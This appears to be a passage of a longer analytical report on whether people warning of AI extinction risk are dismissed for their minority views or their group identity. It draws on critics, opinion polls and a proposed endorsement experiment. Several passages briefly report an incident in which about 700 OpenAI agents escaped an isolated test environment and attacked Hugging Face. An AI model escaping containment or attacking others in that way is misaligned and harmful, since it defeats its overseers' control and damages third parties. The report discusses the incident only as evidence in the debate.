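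Separate institutions could easily make advocates look like outsiders. An ML researcher can quickly judge a stranger's credentials if she has presented at NeurIPS, but may not know how to judge a well-regarded forum post or a good forecasting record. But both works describe how the safety community developed, not how the average ML researcher sees it, and many researchers may have no opinion of it.

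### What critics say about these communities

Some critics see AI risk advocates as a separate group. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres use the acronym TESCREAL for seven ideologies, including rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority). In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), they argue that these ideologies have roots in twentieth-century eugenics and help drive the race to build AI with general human abilities.

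This criticism groups people who warn about AI with people who are eager to build it. In *Will AI really lead to human extinction?*, Kohout (2026), who has built and researched AI herself, similarly looks to the technology world's ideologies to explain its contradictions. A university researcher who accepted this view might see an effective altruist and a technology billionaire as part of the same out-group, even when the effective altruist wants to stop what the billionaire is building.

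Ahmed has been more critical in interviews than in the academic paper. According to the notes for the podcast episode *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, the AI safety community keeps reproducing its own sense of urgency, and much of it rests on American hostility to China. If that is true, the community's alarm is weaker evidence of danger, because its members would be alarmed even if there were little danger.

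None of this measures how common such opinions are. People who write papers and record podcasts about effective altruism are unusually interested in it, and the typical author at NeurIPS may never have heard of TESCREAL. Field mentions that the online debate has begun to turn tribal, with labels such as "doomer" and "accelerationist". "Doomer" is an odd group label because it depends only on a person's opinion, so an ML researcher who becomes alarmed can be called one without joining any group. This is close to Mugny and Pérez's point that open dissent can make an insider look like an outsider.

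### Charges of self-interest

The best-known accusations of self-interest are mostly about companies. In October 2023 Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* that large technology companies were stirring up fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI. That month Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would leave AI in the hands of a few firms. LeCun has not changed his mind. TVW quotes him as saying that the biggest danger is centralised control of AI, because AI will shape all the information people receive.

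A large company might well benefit from rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, and warning that its product could end the world makes the product sound impressive. Listeners should therefore give an executive's warning less weight, by the discounting principle. But the company also takes a risk, because a government that believes the warning might stop it from building its next model. It is not obvious whether a warning helps or hurts the company overall, so it is also unclear how much listeners should discount it.

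The charge also fits some advocates better than others. MIRI has no AI products to protect, and Scher told TVW that building superintelligent AI with current methods would go "catastrophically wrong". MIRI's staff and other full-time advocates could have a different interest, since they depend on donors who worry about AI, many of whom are effective altruists. Ng's complaint does not cover this interest, but a sceptical researcher could raise it just as easily. Critics have interests too. When LeCun made his accusation, Meta was releasing its models openly and stood to lose from restrictions on open models.

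Researchers inside the companies have answered the charge that their warnings are marketing. Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation in a series of posts, which Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes in part. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote, adding that many executives and senior researchers play down their fears in the press to sound sensible. His resignation made the reply more convincing, because an employee who only wanted to promote Anthropic's products would have had little reason to leave.

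Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Her colleague Neel Nanda said he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk. His answer does little to remove the suspicion, because people can usually find a good reason to keep a well-paid job.

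ML researchers may also distrust the surveys. AI Impacts, which runs them, publishes essays with titles such as "Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes", so a researcher could reasonably regard it as an advocate. That is a reason to check how it chose its sample and worded its questions, but the answers still came from ML researchers. In response to complaints about the wording, AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that the 2023 survey asked about outcomes like extinction in four different ways, and that the median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other.

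### Objections to the argument and the evidence

Many objections have nothing to do with who is speaking. For his survey, Field used a language model to extract the main objections from 42 of Gates's interviews, then turned the top nine into statements that people could agree or disagree with. They include claims that human-level AI is too far away to worry about, that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own, and that people can always switch off an AI that behaves badly. None of the nine mentions rationalists, effective altruists or anybody's motives.

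The interviews are some evidence that researchers care more about the argument than about the speaker, but the method favoured that result. Interviewers presented the experts with standard arguments for existential risk and asked what they thought, so the experts talked about the arguments. People may also be reluctant to admit that they judge a claim by who makes it, or may not realise that they do.

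Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* gives two more detailed objections. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says that scientific claims need to be falsifiable, so that people can prove or disprove them. Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon University professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that an AI could easily produce a deadly virus. He compares the task to building a Lego model without instructions, where one misplaced piece can collapse the whole model.

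Advocates have replies to Xing. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project suggests that a superintelligent AI could trick a human into making the virus and releasing it. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, suggests that it could design new life forms in an automated laboratory. Both replies assume an AI much more capable than today's. That assumption helps answer Xing, but it makes Khlaaf's objection harder to answer because nobody can test what such a system would do.

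One way to sort the objections is by whether each would still apply if a respected ML professor with no company ties made the same claim.

| Objection | Would it apply to the professor? |
|---|---|
| Nobody can test the prediction | Yes |
| Making a deadly virus is harder than advocates suppose | Yes |
| People could switch off an AI that behaved badly | Yes |
| Companies warn of extinction to win favourable rules | No |
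| The warning comes from a community that feeds its own alarm | Only if she belonged to it |

Some objections are harder to sort. Khlaaf says that falsifiability keeps scientific claims from resembling religious arguments. This is a point about evidence, but a listener could also hear it as a description of the believers. An objection that would apply to anyone may also come to mind more readily when the speaker is an outsider. Similarly, some of Wood and colleagues' Texas students found a reason to disagree once they learned that a group they disliked shared their opinion.

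How researchers react to new evidence is another way to tell the two kinds of resistance apart. In July 2026, during a test, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face after escaping from an isolated environment. The incident is relevant to whether people can keep AI systems under control, though it does not show that extinction is likely. Researchers whose main complaint was a lack of evidence should become somewhat more worried, whoever tells them about it. Those who mainly distrust the advocates might instead ask who is publicising the incident and why. No survey has yet compared the same researchers' views before and after the incident.

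### When insiders sound the alarm

Many of the people who now warn about AI are ML researchers. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. In September Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent researchers, published a paper with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and others. The same month, Pachocki wrote that racing ahead no matter what seems "absurd" to anyone who understands how serious the stakes are, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

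Hinton and Bengio would be hard to present as outsiders to machine learning. Hinton has a Nobel Prize and Bengio a Turing Award, and both had long careers in the field before they became known for their warnings. Their example makes it less plausible that alarm about AI is enough to mark someone as a rationalist or an effective altruist. It does not show that most researchers agree with them, since eminent scientists can hold unusual views.

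The letter is also weaker evidence of general opinion than its size suggests. Its 1,100 signers selected themselves, and they could be a large or a small share of those who had the chance to sign. Not all employees of AI companies are ML researchers, either. The interviews with company staff aren't a representative sample. Palisade Research, the non-profit that produced them, acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts and that safety teams are overrepresented.

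Academics, who made up two thirds of Field's sample, may also regard company employees as a different group. Many academics work with far less money and computing power than the leading companies have. A professor may see an OpenAI researcher as a fellow expert among officials at a conference session on AI and government, but as a representative of a powerful company in a discussion of who should control AI research. The setting similarly affected how David and Turner's participants saw the feminist faction.

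Some insiders belong to both groups, such as worried employees of AI companies who are also effective altruists or write on LessWrong. A colleague who knows this may attribute their warnings to the movement rather than to anything they have learned at work. It is harder to dismiss an alarmed researcher who has no such connection, so Hinton's warning may do more to make alarm respectable than a warning from a researcher who entered machine learning because she was worried about AI.

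The insiders' estimates also vary widely. Nanda puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and calls that absurdly high. The median answer in AI Impacts' survey was also 10%, though its question included disempowerment as well as extinction. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, sees a chance of more than 10% within the next decade, which is a stronger claim than Nanda's because it has a deadline. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50%. He has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so other researchers have good reason to count him as one of their own, but only a minority of them share his estimate.

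*AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030* (Faisal, 2026) describes an open letter that Nikola Jurkovic wrote to his family on 26 November. Jurkovic is a researcher at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. He wrote that unless companies slow down substantially, humanity has roughly an even chance of being destroyed or disempowered before the end of 2030. ML researchers might see him as a technical colleague, which would make him a minority only in his views, or as a member of the safety community, which would make him a double minority.

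Outsiders can gain some credibility with insiders by citing the insiders' own estimates. When Scher, an advocate from MIRI, quoted the survey's median on television, he was passing on an estimate by ML researchers. A researcher who distrusts MIRI can still check the number, and may find it harder to dismiss than Scher's own opinion. But the number supports only the claim that the risk is worth taking seriously. If Scher also said that catastrophe is the most likely outcome, as Soares does, he would again be an outsider with a minority view.

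## Whether the wider public treats AI risk advocates as a double minority

AI risk advocates voice a popular opinion when they say AI is dangerous, but not when they say it will probably kill everyone. It is less clear whether the public sees them as a separate group. Hardly anybody had heard of effective altruism in 2024, but in the autumn of 2026 the Trump administration and its allies began attacking it by name.

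### Worry about AI and support for slowing it down

Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults in June how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. Of these, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. Semafor reports that nearly four in ten adults in a 2026 poll by Bentley University and Gallup thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Neither question mentioned catastrophe, and many people may have been thinking of jobs, which nearly eight in ten expected AI to reduce.

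Many Americans also want AI to develop more slowly. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 55% said a slowdown would be good and 13% said it would be bad, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In an AP-NORC poll covered in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), nearly two thirds said AI was developing too fast. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it.

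A pause in AI development has less support. In a mid-September Politico survey of 2,064 adults, 48% wanted a pause, 31% wanted development to continue unabated and 22% didn't know (The Blaze, *Poll*, 2026). However, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of American voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI. These results are compatible, since a voter can object to superintelligence and still want better medical software.

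Politico also surveyed people in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*, a Russian news report, gives figures of 50.8% for Britain, 50.2% for Canada, 48.3% for France, 47.7% for the United States and 45.1% for Germany. It describes these as the share of people who see a danger in uncontrolled AI, but they probably measure support for a pause, since the American figure matches the 48% who wanted one. Spain was the least worried of the six countries.

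An advocate who asks an American audience for slower development therefore holds the popular view and is at most a minority in identity. Public support may fade, though. The September polls came shortly after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and the leading companies' calls for a slowdown, which 69% of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents said they had followed.

### How many people expect extinction

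Answers about extinction depend heavily on the question. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports how many people are concerned about a threat to human survival. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (The Pulse of NH) covers an October poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post* in which people rated how high the risk was. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey in late May and early June in which 3,008 registered voters were asked how likely extinction was. The table compares these results with Politico's.

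| Opinion | Share of respondents | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned about AI's potential threat to human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 63% | The Blaze |
| The growth of AI brings a high risk of human extinction | 33% | The Pulse of NH |
| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% | Jain |
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | The Blaze |

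Depending on the wording, between about a sixth and a third of the public agree with an advocate who predicts extinction. The 73% in the first row do not necessarily agree with her. She holds a minority opinion in front of most audiences, but in a typical room of thirty people, between five and ten would already agree with her, whereas the confederates in the 1982 experiment had only each other to agree with them.

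Concern about extinction has not risen steadily, either. When YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults in April 2023 about the possibility that AI would end the human race, 46% were concerned. By the end of 2024 the figure was 36%, in a survey of 1,110 adults described by MarketingProfs. It rose again during 2025, according to YouGov. Quinnipiac's 73% is much higher, but its question was about a threat to survival, which may not end in extinction.

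Many people who say extinction is likely don't treat it as urgent. In Jain's survey, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, including 25% who did not list AI among their two most important issues. Only 6% of all voters listed it. Some people may have said "likely" to express a general dislike of AI, while others may believe it but see nothing they can do.

This low priority matters because many advocates go further than saying that extinction is possible. Some effective altruists, for example, argue that AI risk deserves more attention than poverty or disease. A listener who shares their worry may still think they have lost their sense of proportion. In the poll for ABC and the *Post*, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% saw a high risk of large job losses. Most of the audience would agree with an advocate who began with hacking.

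### How many people have heard of effective altruism

In April 2022 Rethink Priorities, a think tank with close ties to effective altruism, asked 6,130 American adults whether they had heard of the movement (described in its report *How many people have heard of effective altruism?*). Such surveys need checks, because people claim to know a term when they only recognise the words in it. In one survey, 8% claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers had made up.

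Seven months later, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been the public face of effective altruism, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. The Nonlinear Library, a podcast of posts from the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an October 2023 survey that found no dramatic rise in awareness of the movement since 2022, despite the scandal. *Pulse 2024* reports the results of a similar survey the following year.

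| Survey | Claimed to have heard of it | Passed a lenient check | Passed a strict check |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 19% | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| October 2023 | 16% | 3% | About 1% |
| July–September 2024 | 12% | 2% | Under 1% |

Awareness seems to have fallen, but so few people pass the checks that small differences in the sample or in how researchers judge the answers could explain the change. The 2023 estimate of 3% has a range of 1.7% to 4.4%. Either way, most people who read about FTX evidently did not get a clear idea of effective altruism from it.

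People who knew of the movement mostly liked it. In 2024, 70% of those who passed the lenient check were positive and 22% were negative, compared with 51% and 38% of those who passed the strict check. These percentages describe very few people. Even a sample of 5,000 would include fewer than 50 who passed the strict check, so the margin of error on the 51% would be at least 14 percentage points. The percentages also don't show how much FTX's collapse hurt the movement's reputation, since that would require comparable ratings from before the collapse.

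Rationalists are probably even less well known. Their name also makes them hard to ask about, because many people who have never heard of LessWrong consider themselves rational.

### Why an unknown label does little harm

Listeners have little reason to resist an advocate because of a group label they do not recognise. They need some idea of what her group wants to suspect her of self-interest, and they need to see a contrast between that group and their own to reject her for belonging to it. In the Greek experiment on pollution, "group Y" meant nothing to participants until the experimenters told them that they themselves belonged to group X.

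Introducing someone as "a prominent effective altruist" would have put off very few people in a general audience in 2024. If 2% of the audience knew what effective altruism was and 22% of those people disliked it, the introduction would have put off about four people in every thousand.

An advocate without a label can still be an outsider. Listeners who notice that she has an Oxford degree and works in San Francisco may decide she is one of the technology people. That could count against her, since only 27% of Americans in the Bentley-Gallup poll trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. However, the executives who called for a slowdown in September came from the same industry, and more than half the public liked the idea, perhaps because it seemed to go against their own interests.

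An unfamiliar label also gives whoever explains it first a chance to shape people's opinion of it. In one survey, people who had never heard of effective altruism read a description of it and reacted more positively than people who already knew the movement. The researchers wrote that description, and an opponent would describe the movement differently.

### How critics have described the movement

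Critics at first concentrated on money and influence. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, was helping to pay for AI advisers in congressional offices. Two years later David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that would suit it. In 2025 technology investors and executives also set up Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes candidates who support strict rules on AI. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections.

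Coxon's resignation in September 2026 drew much more attention to the movement itself. DataRepublican says in *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned* that his announcement received 170 million views and that right-wing commentators soon asked whether it was part of a campaign. They looked into who funded organisations such as METR and kept finding effective altruists.

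The Department of War then posted the slogan "Americanism, not Effective Altruism". The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* treats the post as the start of the movement's feud with the White House. According to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), a White House memo accused effective altruists of preferring to save "shrimp over families", the *New York Post* called them a "wacky cult", and Sacks described a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted tougher AI regulation.

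DataRepublican cites animal welfare research in which Rethink Priorities gave 32 shrimp the same "moral weight" as one human, though she adds that the researchers did not claim to have established an absolute exchange rate. The research has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, but it gives listeners the impression that effective altruists have different loyalties from their own. According to social identity theory, that sort of contrast makes people resist.

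Dossier's conservative article *What Is Effective Altruism* calls the movement a "secular cult" that puts calculations of usefulness above family, God and country, and it associates effective altruists with voting for Democrats. This presents the followers of an obscure philosophy to conservative readers as political opponents.

Critics on the left describe almost the opposite group. *The New Republic* argues that effective altruism excuses great wealth and has helped technology billionaires gain power, although it accepts that some effective altruists fund worthwhile projects. Émile Torres, who co-wrote the TESCREAL critique, also calls the movement a dangerous cult. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, warns that a stock market flotation by Anthropic would bring the movement billions of dollars. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*,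 accuses the rationalist community of fostering abusive experiments and race science. Left-wing and right-wing listeners could therefore see the same advocate as an outsider for incompatible reasons.

Calling advocates a "cult" also implies that they agree because they repeat what the group expects. The commentators who traced the funding made a similar argument, and it has some merit, since ten organisations with the same donor do not provide ten independent opinions. But donors who fear AI look for people who already share that fear, so a common donor does not show that the money produced the opinion.

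### What the advocates reply

Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misinterpret them and that the movement could explain them better. He sees the attention as an opportunity because people are now curious. Other members object to being seen as a group at all. Shanil Wijesinghe, who works at a Canadian non-profit, called effective altruism "values-based" and "not an identity-based movement".

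Wijesinghe's distinction may be accurate, but it probably won't persuade a hostile audience. Listeners can see people as an out-group even if those people don't think of themselves as a group. Effective altruists also hold conferences and run organisations with "effective altruism" in the name, which makes it easy to see them as a group. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, now distances himself from the movement, but AFP still describes him as a key figure in its early days.

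The philosopher Peter Singer, whose 1972 essay on famine helped inspire effective altruism, responded by defending the movement's record in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026). He points out that donors have directed $1.4 billion to charities through the evaluator GiveWell, and that effective altruists were warning a decade ago that AI systems might not do what people wanted. He cites the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face as evidence that they were right. He also says he is not an "AI doomer" and believes AI can go well.

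A record of correct predictions is a good answer to the charge that advocates merely repeat what their group believes, but the Hugging Face attack does not confirm the more extreme prediction of extinction. Singer is also an awkward messenger to conservatives. He spends much of the article attacking the Trump administration, which confirms to them that he is on the other side, and *Dossier* uses his controversial views on newborn infants against the whole movement.

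### Whether the attacks have changed opinions

There is little direct evidence that the attacks have changed what the public thinks. The awareness figures from 2022 to 2024 are too old to show the effect of the 2026 coverage, and nobody seems to have published a survey that asked the same people about effective altruism and AI risk before and after that coverage. The attacks could easily have made the movement better known without making it less popular, especially among people who dislike the administration.

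National polls offer indirect evidence. In Politico's survey, taken less than a week after Coxon's announcement, 34% of people on the right and 43% of people on the left thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity or posed a significant risk of doing so. In the October poll for ABC and the *Post*, 24% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction. The gap was 9 points in the first poll and 16 in the second, as one would expect if the attacks had reassured Republicans.

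But the polls are not comparable enough to show this. They used different questions, and Politico sorted people by how they had voted in 2024. Even with identical questions, sampling error could explain the change. If each poll had included 700 people from each side, the gap would have had to change by about 7 points to be statistically significant, which is roughly the change observed. Trump had also called warnings about AI a "hoax", which could have led many Republicans to worry less even if they had never heard of effective altruism.

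Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’* describes how a liberal journalist, who says he lacks expertise in AI, reacted when he noticed how many of the people warning about extinction were effective altruists or rationalists. He considers much of their thinking absurd, and their prominence gives him "a lot of pause". He discounts their warning but refuses to conclude that AI is therefore safe. A single political journalist is a poor guide to the public, though, and few voters will have spent as long thinking about longtermism.

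### Conservatives, religious audiences and officials

Conservatives are more divided over AI than the attacks might suggest. In Politico's survey, 44% of people on the right wanted a pause and 40% wanted development to continue, compared with 58% and 28% on the left. On each side, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. An advocate who asks conservatives for a pause therefore does not face a united majority, but she may lose support if she seems to belong to a left-wing movement. Steve Bannon, a close ally of Trump who has also called for federal action on AI, would not have that problem.

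Religious conservatives may likewise accept the warning but reject the people who usually give it. The Washington Stand's *Americans’ Approval of Artificial Intelligence Is Plummeting* (2026), an article in a Christian conservative outlet, opens with company executives' fears that AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years. A reader could take those fears seriously and still agree with *Dossier* that effective altruists have no proper respect for God or family. Such a reader would see an effective altruist as an outsider with an acceptable view, but might not see a pastor with the same message as a minority in either sense. Both articles are evidence of what writers think will appeal to religious readers, not necessarily of what those readers believe.

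Officials and their staff are the people most likely to know the label. *Pulse 2024* found more awareness of effective altruism among people with more education, higher incomes and ages between 25 and 44, and many political aides fit that description. Officials and staff who work on AI have even more reason to know the label, because effective altruists fund some of the organisations that advise them. The calculation that showed the label to be almost harmless with the general public therefore does not apply to them.

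To the Trump administration, an effective altruist who calls for strict rules is probably a double minority, because the president rejects her view and a White House memo attacks her movement. Views in Congress are more mixed. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, has proposed a ban on developing superintelligence. Even a sympathetic member may hesitate to quote an effective altruist in public if doing so could bring press attacks or super PAC advertisements. Advocates may therefore have more influence in private meetings than is visible in votes and speeches, as the rival school did in Martin's secret ballots.

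## How to test whether a speaker's identity weakens an AI warning

To learn whether people reject a warning because an effective altruist gave it, a researcher would have to show people the same warning, randomly vary the description of its author, and compare their opinions afterwards. Polls and press attacks cannot isolate that effect. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment in which the warning's author is described as an effective altruist or a rationalist. A few experiments have varied other things about the source of a message on AI.

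Researchers call this design an endorsement experiment. According to *Geopolitical alignment* (2026), it is useful when direct questions about a group are sensitive. Someone who would not admit to disliking effective altruists might still think less of a proposal when told that effective altruists endorse it. But the paper applies the method to language models, so its results are not evidence about human audiences.

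### The closest experiments

The best evidence concerns AI's use of energy. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested 2,142 American adults, most of whom read a short text. One version claimed that AI could greatly reduce energy use in buildings, and another that AI could use as much electricity as whole countries. Each version came in two almost identical forms, one citing a scientist and the other a news article. A control group read nothing.

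Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. Compared with the control group, the negative text lowered ratings by 28.4 points when it cited a scientist and by 30.4 when it cited a news article. The news article's effect was 2 points larger, with a 95% interval of about −6 to 10 based on the published standard errors. Citing the scientist produced 4.3 points more support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies than citing the news article, with an interval of about −2 to 11.

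One standard deviation on the environment question was about 60 points, so the negative text itself shifted answers by about half a standard deviation. The choice of source probably changed that effect by less than 0.16 standard deviations, but a difference of 0.1 is still possible. Of the 14 outcomes, the source made a significant difference only to the appeal of an AI-enabled fridge. With two texts tested on each outcome, chance alone would produce about one such result.

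People's stated trust was a poor guide to influence here. The control group rated their trust in scientists at 74 out of 100 and in the news media at 47, yet the two sources had similar effects. This is a reason for caution about surveys of trust, which do not show whose warning would change the most minds. In one such survey, by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the sources that American adults trusted on AI safety included university researchers, international bodies and researchers at non-profits, while one in five adults trusted nobody.

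But scientists and journalists are not obvious out-groups for most Americans, and the negative text was mostly numbers that readers could find alarming no matter who supplied them. A prediction of extinction is harder to check, so its source may matter more.

*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment closer in subject. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults each spent 40 seconds looking at a mock social media post about an AI risk. The post came from one of six sources: an AI, scientists, the government, AI companies, traditional media or popular science commentators. Zhang's description of the data gives no effect sizes. With about 106 people per source, the experiment was likely to detect a difference between two sources only if it was around 0.4 standard deviations or larger. None of the six sources was an advocacy group or a movement.

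The closest thing to such a test on AI experts is part of Field's survey, which randomly assigned respondents to read one of four texts. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *WIRED* article that did not mention existential risk. No text had a significant effect on opinions, but only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. Readers found Russell's text the most convincing, but because each author had written a different text, the survey cannot separate the effect of his reputation from the effect of his argument.

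Two other studies did not randomly assign speakers. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that reacted to scripts about AI risk. In July the script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August the script replaced these warnings with an account of the attack on Hugging Face, which most participants had not heard of, and the argument became much more persuasive. Because the speakers and the content changed together, the improvement could have come from dropping the executives or from adding a real example.

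Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people before and after a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. Of the attendees with little prior knowledge, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised their estimate, and 20% lowered it. An outsider's warning might well have this effect on experts, but experts may also just have firmer opinions. Only 89 people answered both surveys, and all had chosen to attend.

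Other relevant tests may be unpublished. A survey team whose clients include the Centre for Effective Altruism mentions many message-testing experiments for effective altruist organisations in a funding proposal on Manifund. More than 80% of the team's projects are private commissions.

### Why famous speakers are a poor test

Putting Geoffrey Hinton's name on one copy of a warning and Dario Amodei's on another would not isolate the effect of group membership, because the two men also differ in fame, expertise, likeability and apparent motive. According to Fortune (2026), Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely, and put the odds of catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave a similar estimate, putting the odds of extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people called this either a blunder or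 fear marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public.

Some speakers also belong to several groups that an audience might dislike. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Anthropic received early investment from Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the AI safety movement's most influential donors. A listener could distrust Amodei because of his company or because of the movement, and comparing him with Hinton would not show which.

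Even speakers with similar affiliations can get very different receptions. Mrinank Sharma and Jacob Coxon both resigned from Anthropic in 2026 with public warnings. Sharma's announcement had roughly 1 million views in its first 48 hours, while Coxon's had over 110 million by 9 September. Views measure attention more than agreement. The two also wrote different things at different times, and Hubinger publicly supported Coxon.

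Replacing the names with job titles does not fully solve the problem. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, found that American adults had a worse opinion of AI scientists than of climate scientists or scientists in general, so the label "AI scientist" conveys more than expertise. A cleaner experiment would use unknown speakers with identical careers.

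### The missing experiment

The experiment needs four conditions, with an insider and an outsider each arguing for a majority and a minority view. Every participant could read a warning by the same invented computer scientist, with only one sentence of her biography changed. For ML researchers, that sentence could say either that she mentors students at a local school or that she is active in effective altruism. Her degrees, job and publications would make her a colleague in both versions, so this would test whether ML researchers treat a colleague as an outsider when she also belongs to another community.

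The public is harder to test because it contains many groups. The researcher could first ask participants which communities matter to them, then tell some churchgoers, for example, that the scientist is active in a church and others that the scientist is active in effective altruism.

Most of the public would also need an explanation of the label. In 2024, about 2% of American adults knew what effective altruism was. If the label reduced agreement by half a standard deviation among those people and had no effect on anyone else, the average effect would be 0.01 standard deviations. Detecting it would require about 157,000 people in each cell. More people probably know the label now, but an explanation is still necessary. Its wording could determine the result, so some participants should read an explanation by a supporter and others one by a critic.

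After reading the warning, participants would say how far they agree with it and answer a related question it does not raise, such as whether AI companies should have to report dangerous incidents. They would then rate how much the scientist stands to gain, how competent and likeable she is, and how far they see her as one of their own. These ratings would come last because asking about her motives earlier might create the suspicion that the question is meant to measure.

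Ratings alone cannot show that suspicion causes disagreement, so the researcher should also vary what participants read about the speaker's stake. Some could read that her employer depends on donors who worry about AI, and others that she gave up a well-paid job to speak.

Half the participants would be told that others will see their names and answers, and the other half would answer anonymously. Two weeks later, everyone would answer again without rereading the warning, then say whether they remember who wrote it. This would help test whether the foreign activists in Switzerland gained influence because people forgot the source. A control group that reads no warning would show whether an outsider's warning only persuades fewer people or pushes readers in the opposite direction.

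### Choosing a majority view

A suitable majority view has clear support but leaves room for persuasion. If almost everyone already agrees with a claim, neither speaker can raise agreement much, so the gap between insider and outsider will shrink. The gap on the minority view would not shrink in the same way, so the result could look like compounding when there was none.

For ML researchers, the majority view could be that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, since 77% of Field's respondents agreed with this. The minority view could be that AI will probably cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment. The claim that safety work is worthwhile may already be too popular to serve as the minority view, since only 17% agreed that such work often slows progress and wastes time.

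A test on the public needs a different pair of claims, one that most people accept and one that few do. ScienceBlog describes a poll in which majorities across the political spectrum thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Even among people who expected AI to be very good for the country, 43% agreed. The claim that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity is clearly a minority view, with 17% support in Politico's survey. The view that AI is very or extremely risky for society is too close to half to fit either category, since 48.6% of American adults held it in an October 2025 survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026).

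The claims in each pair differ in more than popularity, because a prediction of extinction is harder to defend than a call for concern. Most of that difference cancels out, since the test compares the gap between insider and outsider on one claim with the gap on the other. But a prediction of extinction is also hard to check, which could widen the gap on that claim. Using several claims of each kind would help. A pilot survey should also ask participants how common they think each view is.

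### How many people the experiment needs

If the outcome is in standard deviations and each cell contains n people, the average in one cell has a variance of 1/n. A gap between two cells has a variance of 2/n. Compounding is a difference between two gaps, so it involves four cells and has a variance of 4/n. For 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the effect d must again be about 2.8 standard errors. The number of people per cell is therefore

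n = 2 × 2.8² / d² for a gap between two cells, and

n = 4 × 2.8² / d² for compounding.

| Effect | People per cell | People in all |
|---|---|---|
| Gap of 0.2 between two speakers | 390 | 780 |
| Gap of 0.1 between two speakers | 1,570 | 3,140 |
| Compounding of 0.2 | 785 | 3,140 |
| Compounding of 0.1 | 3,140 | just over 12,500 |
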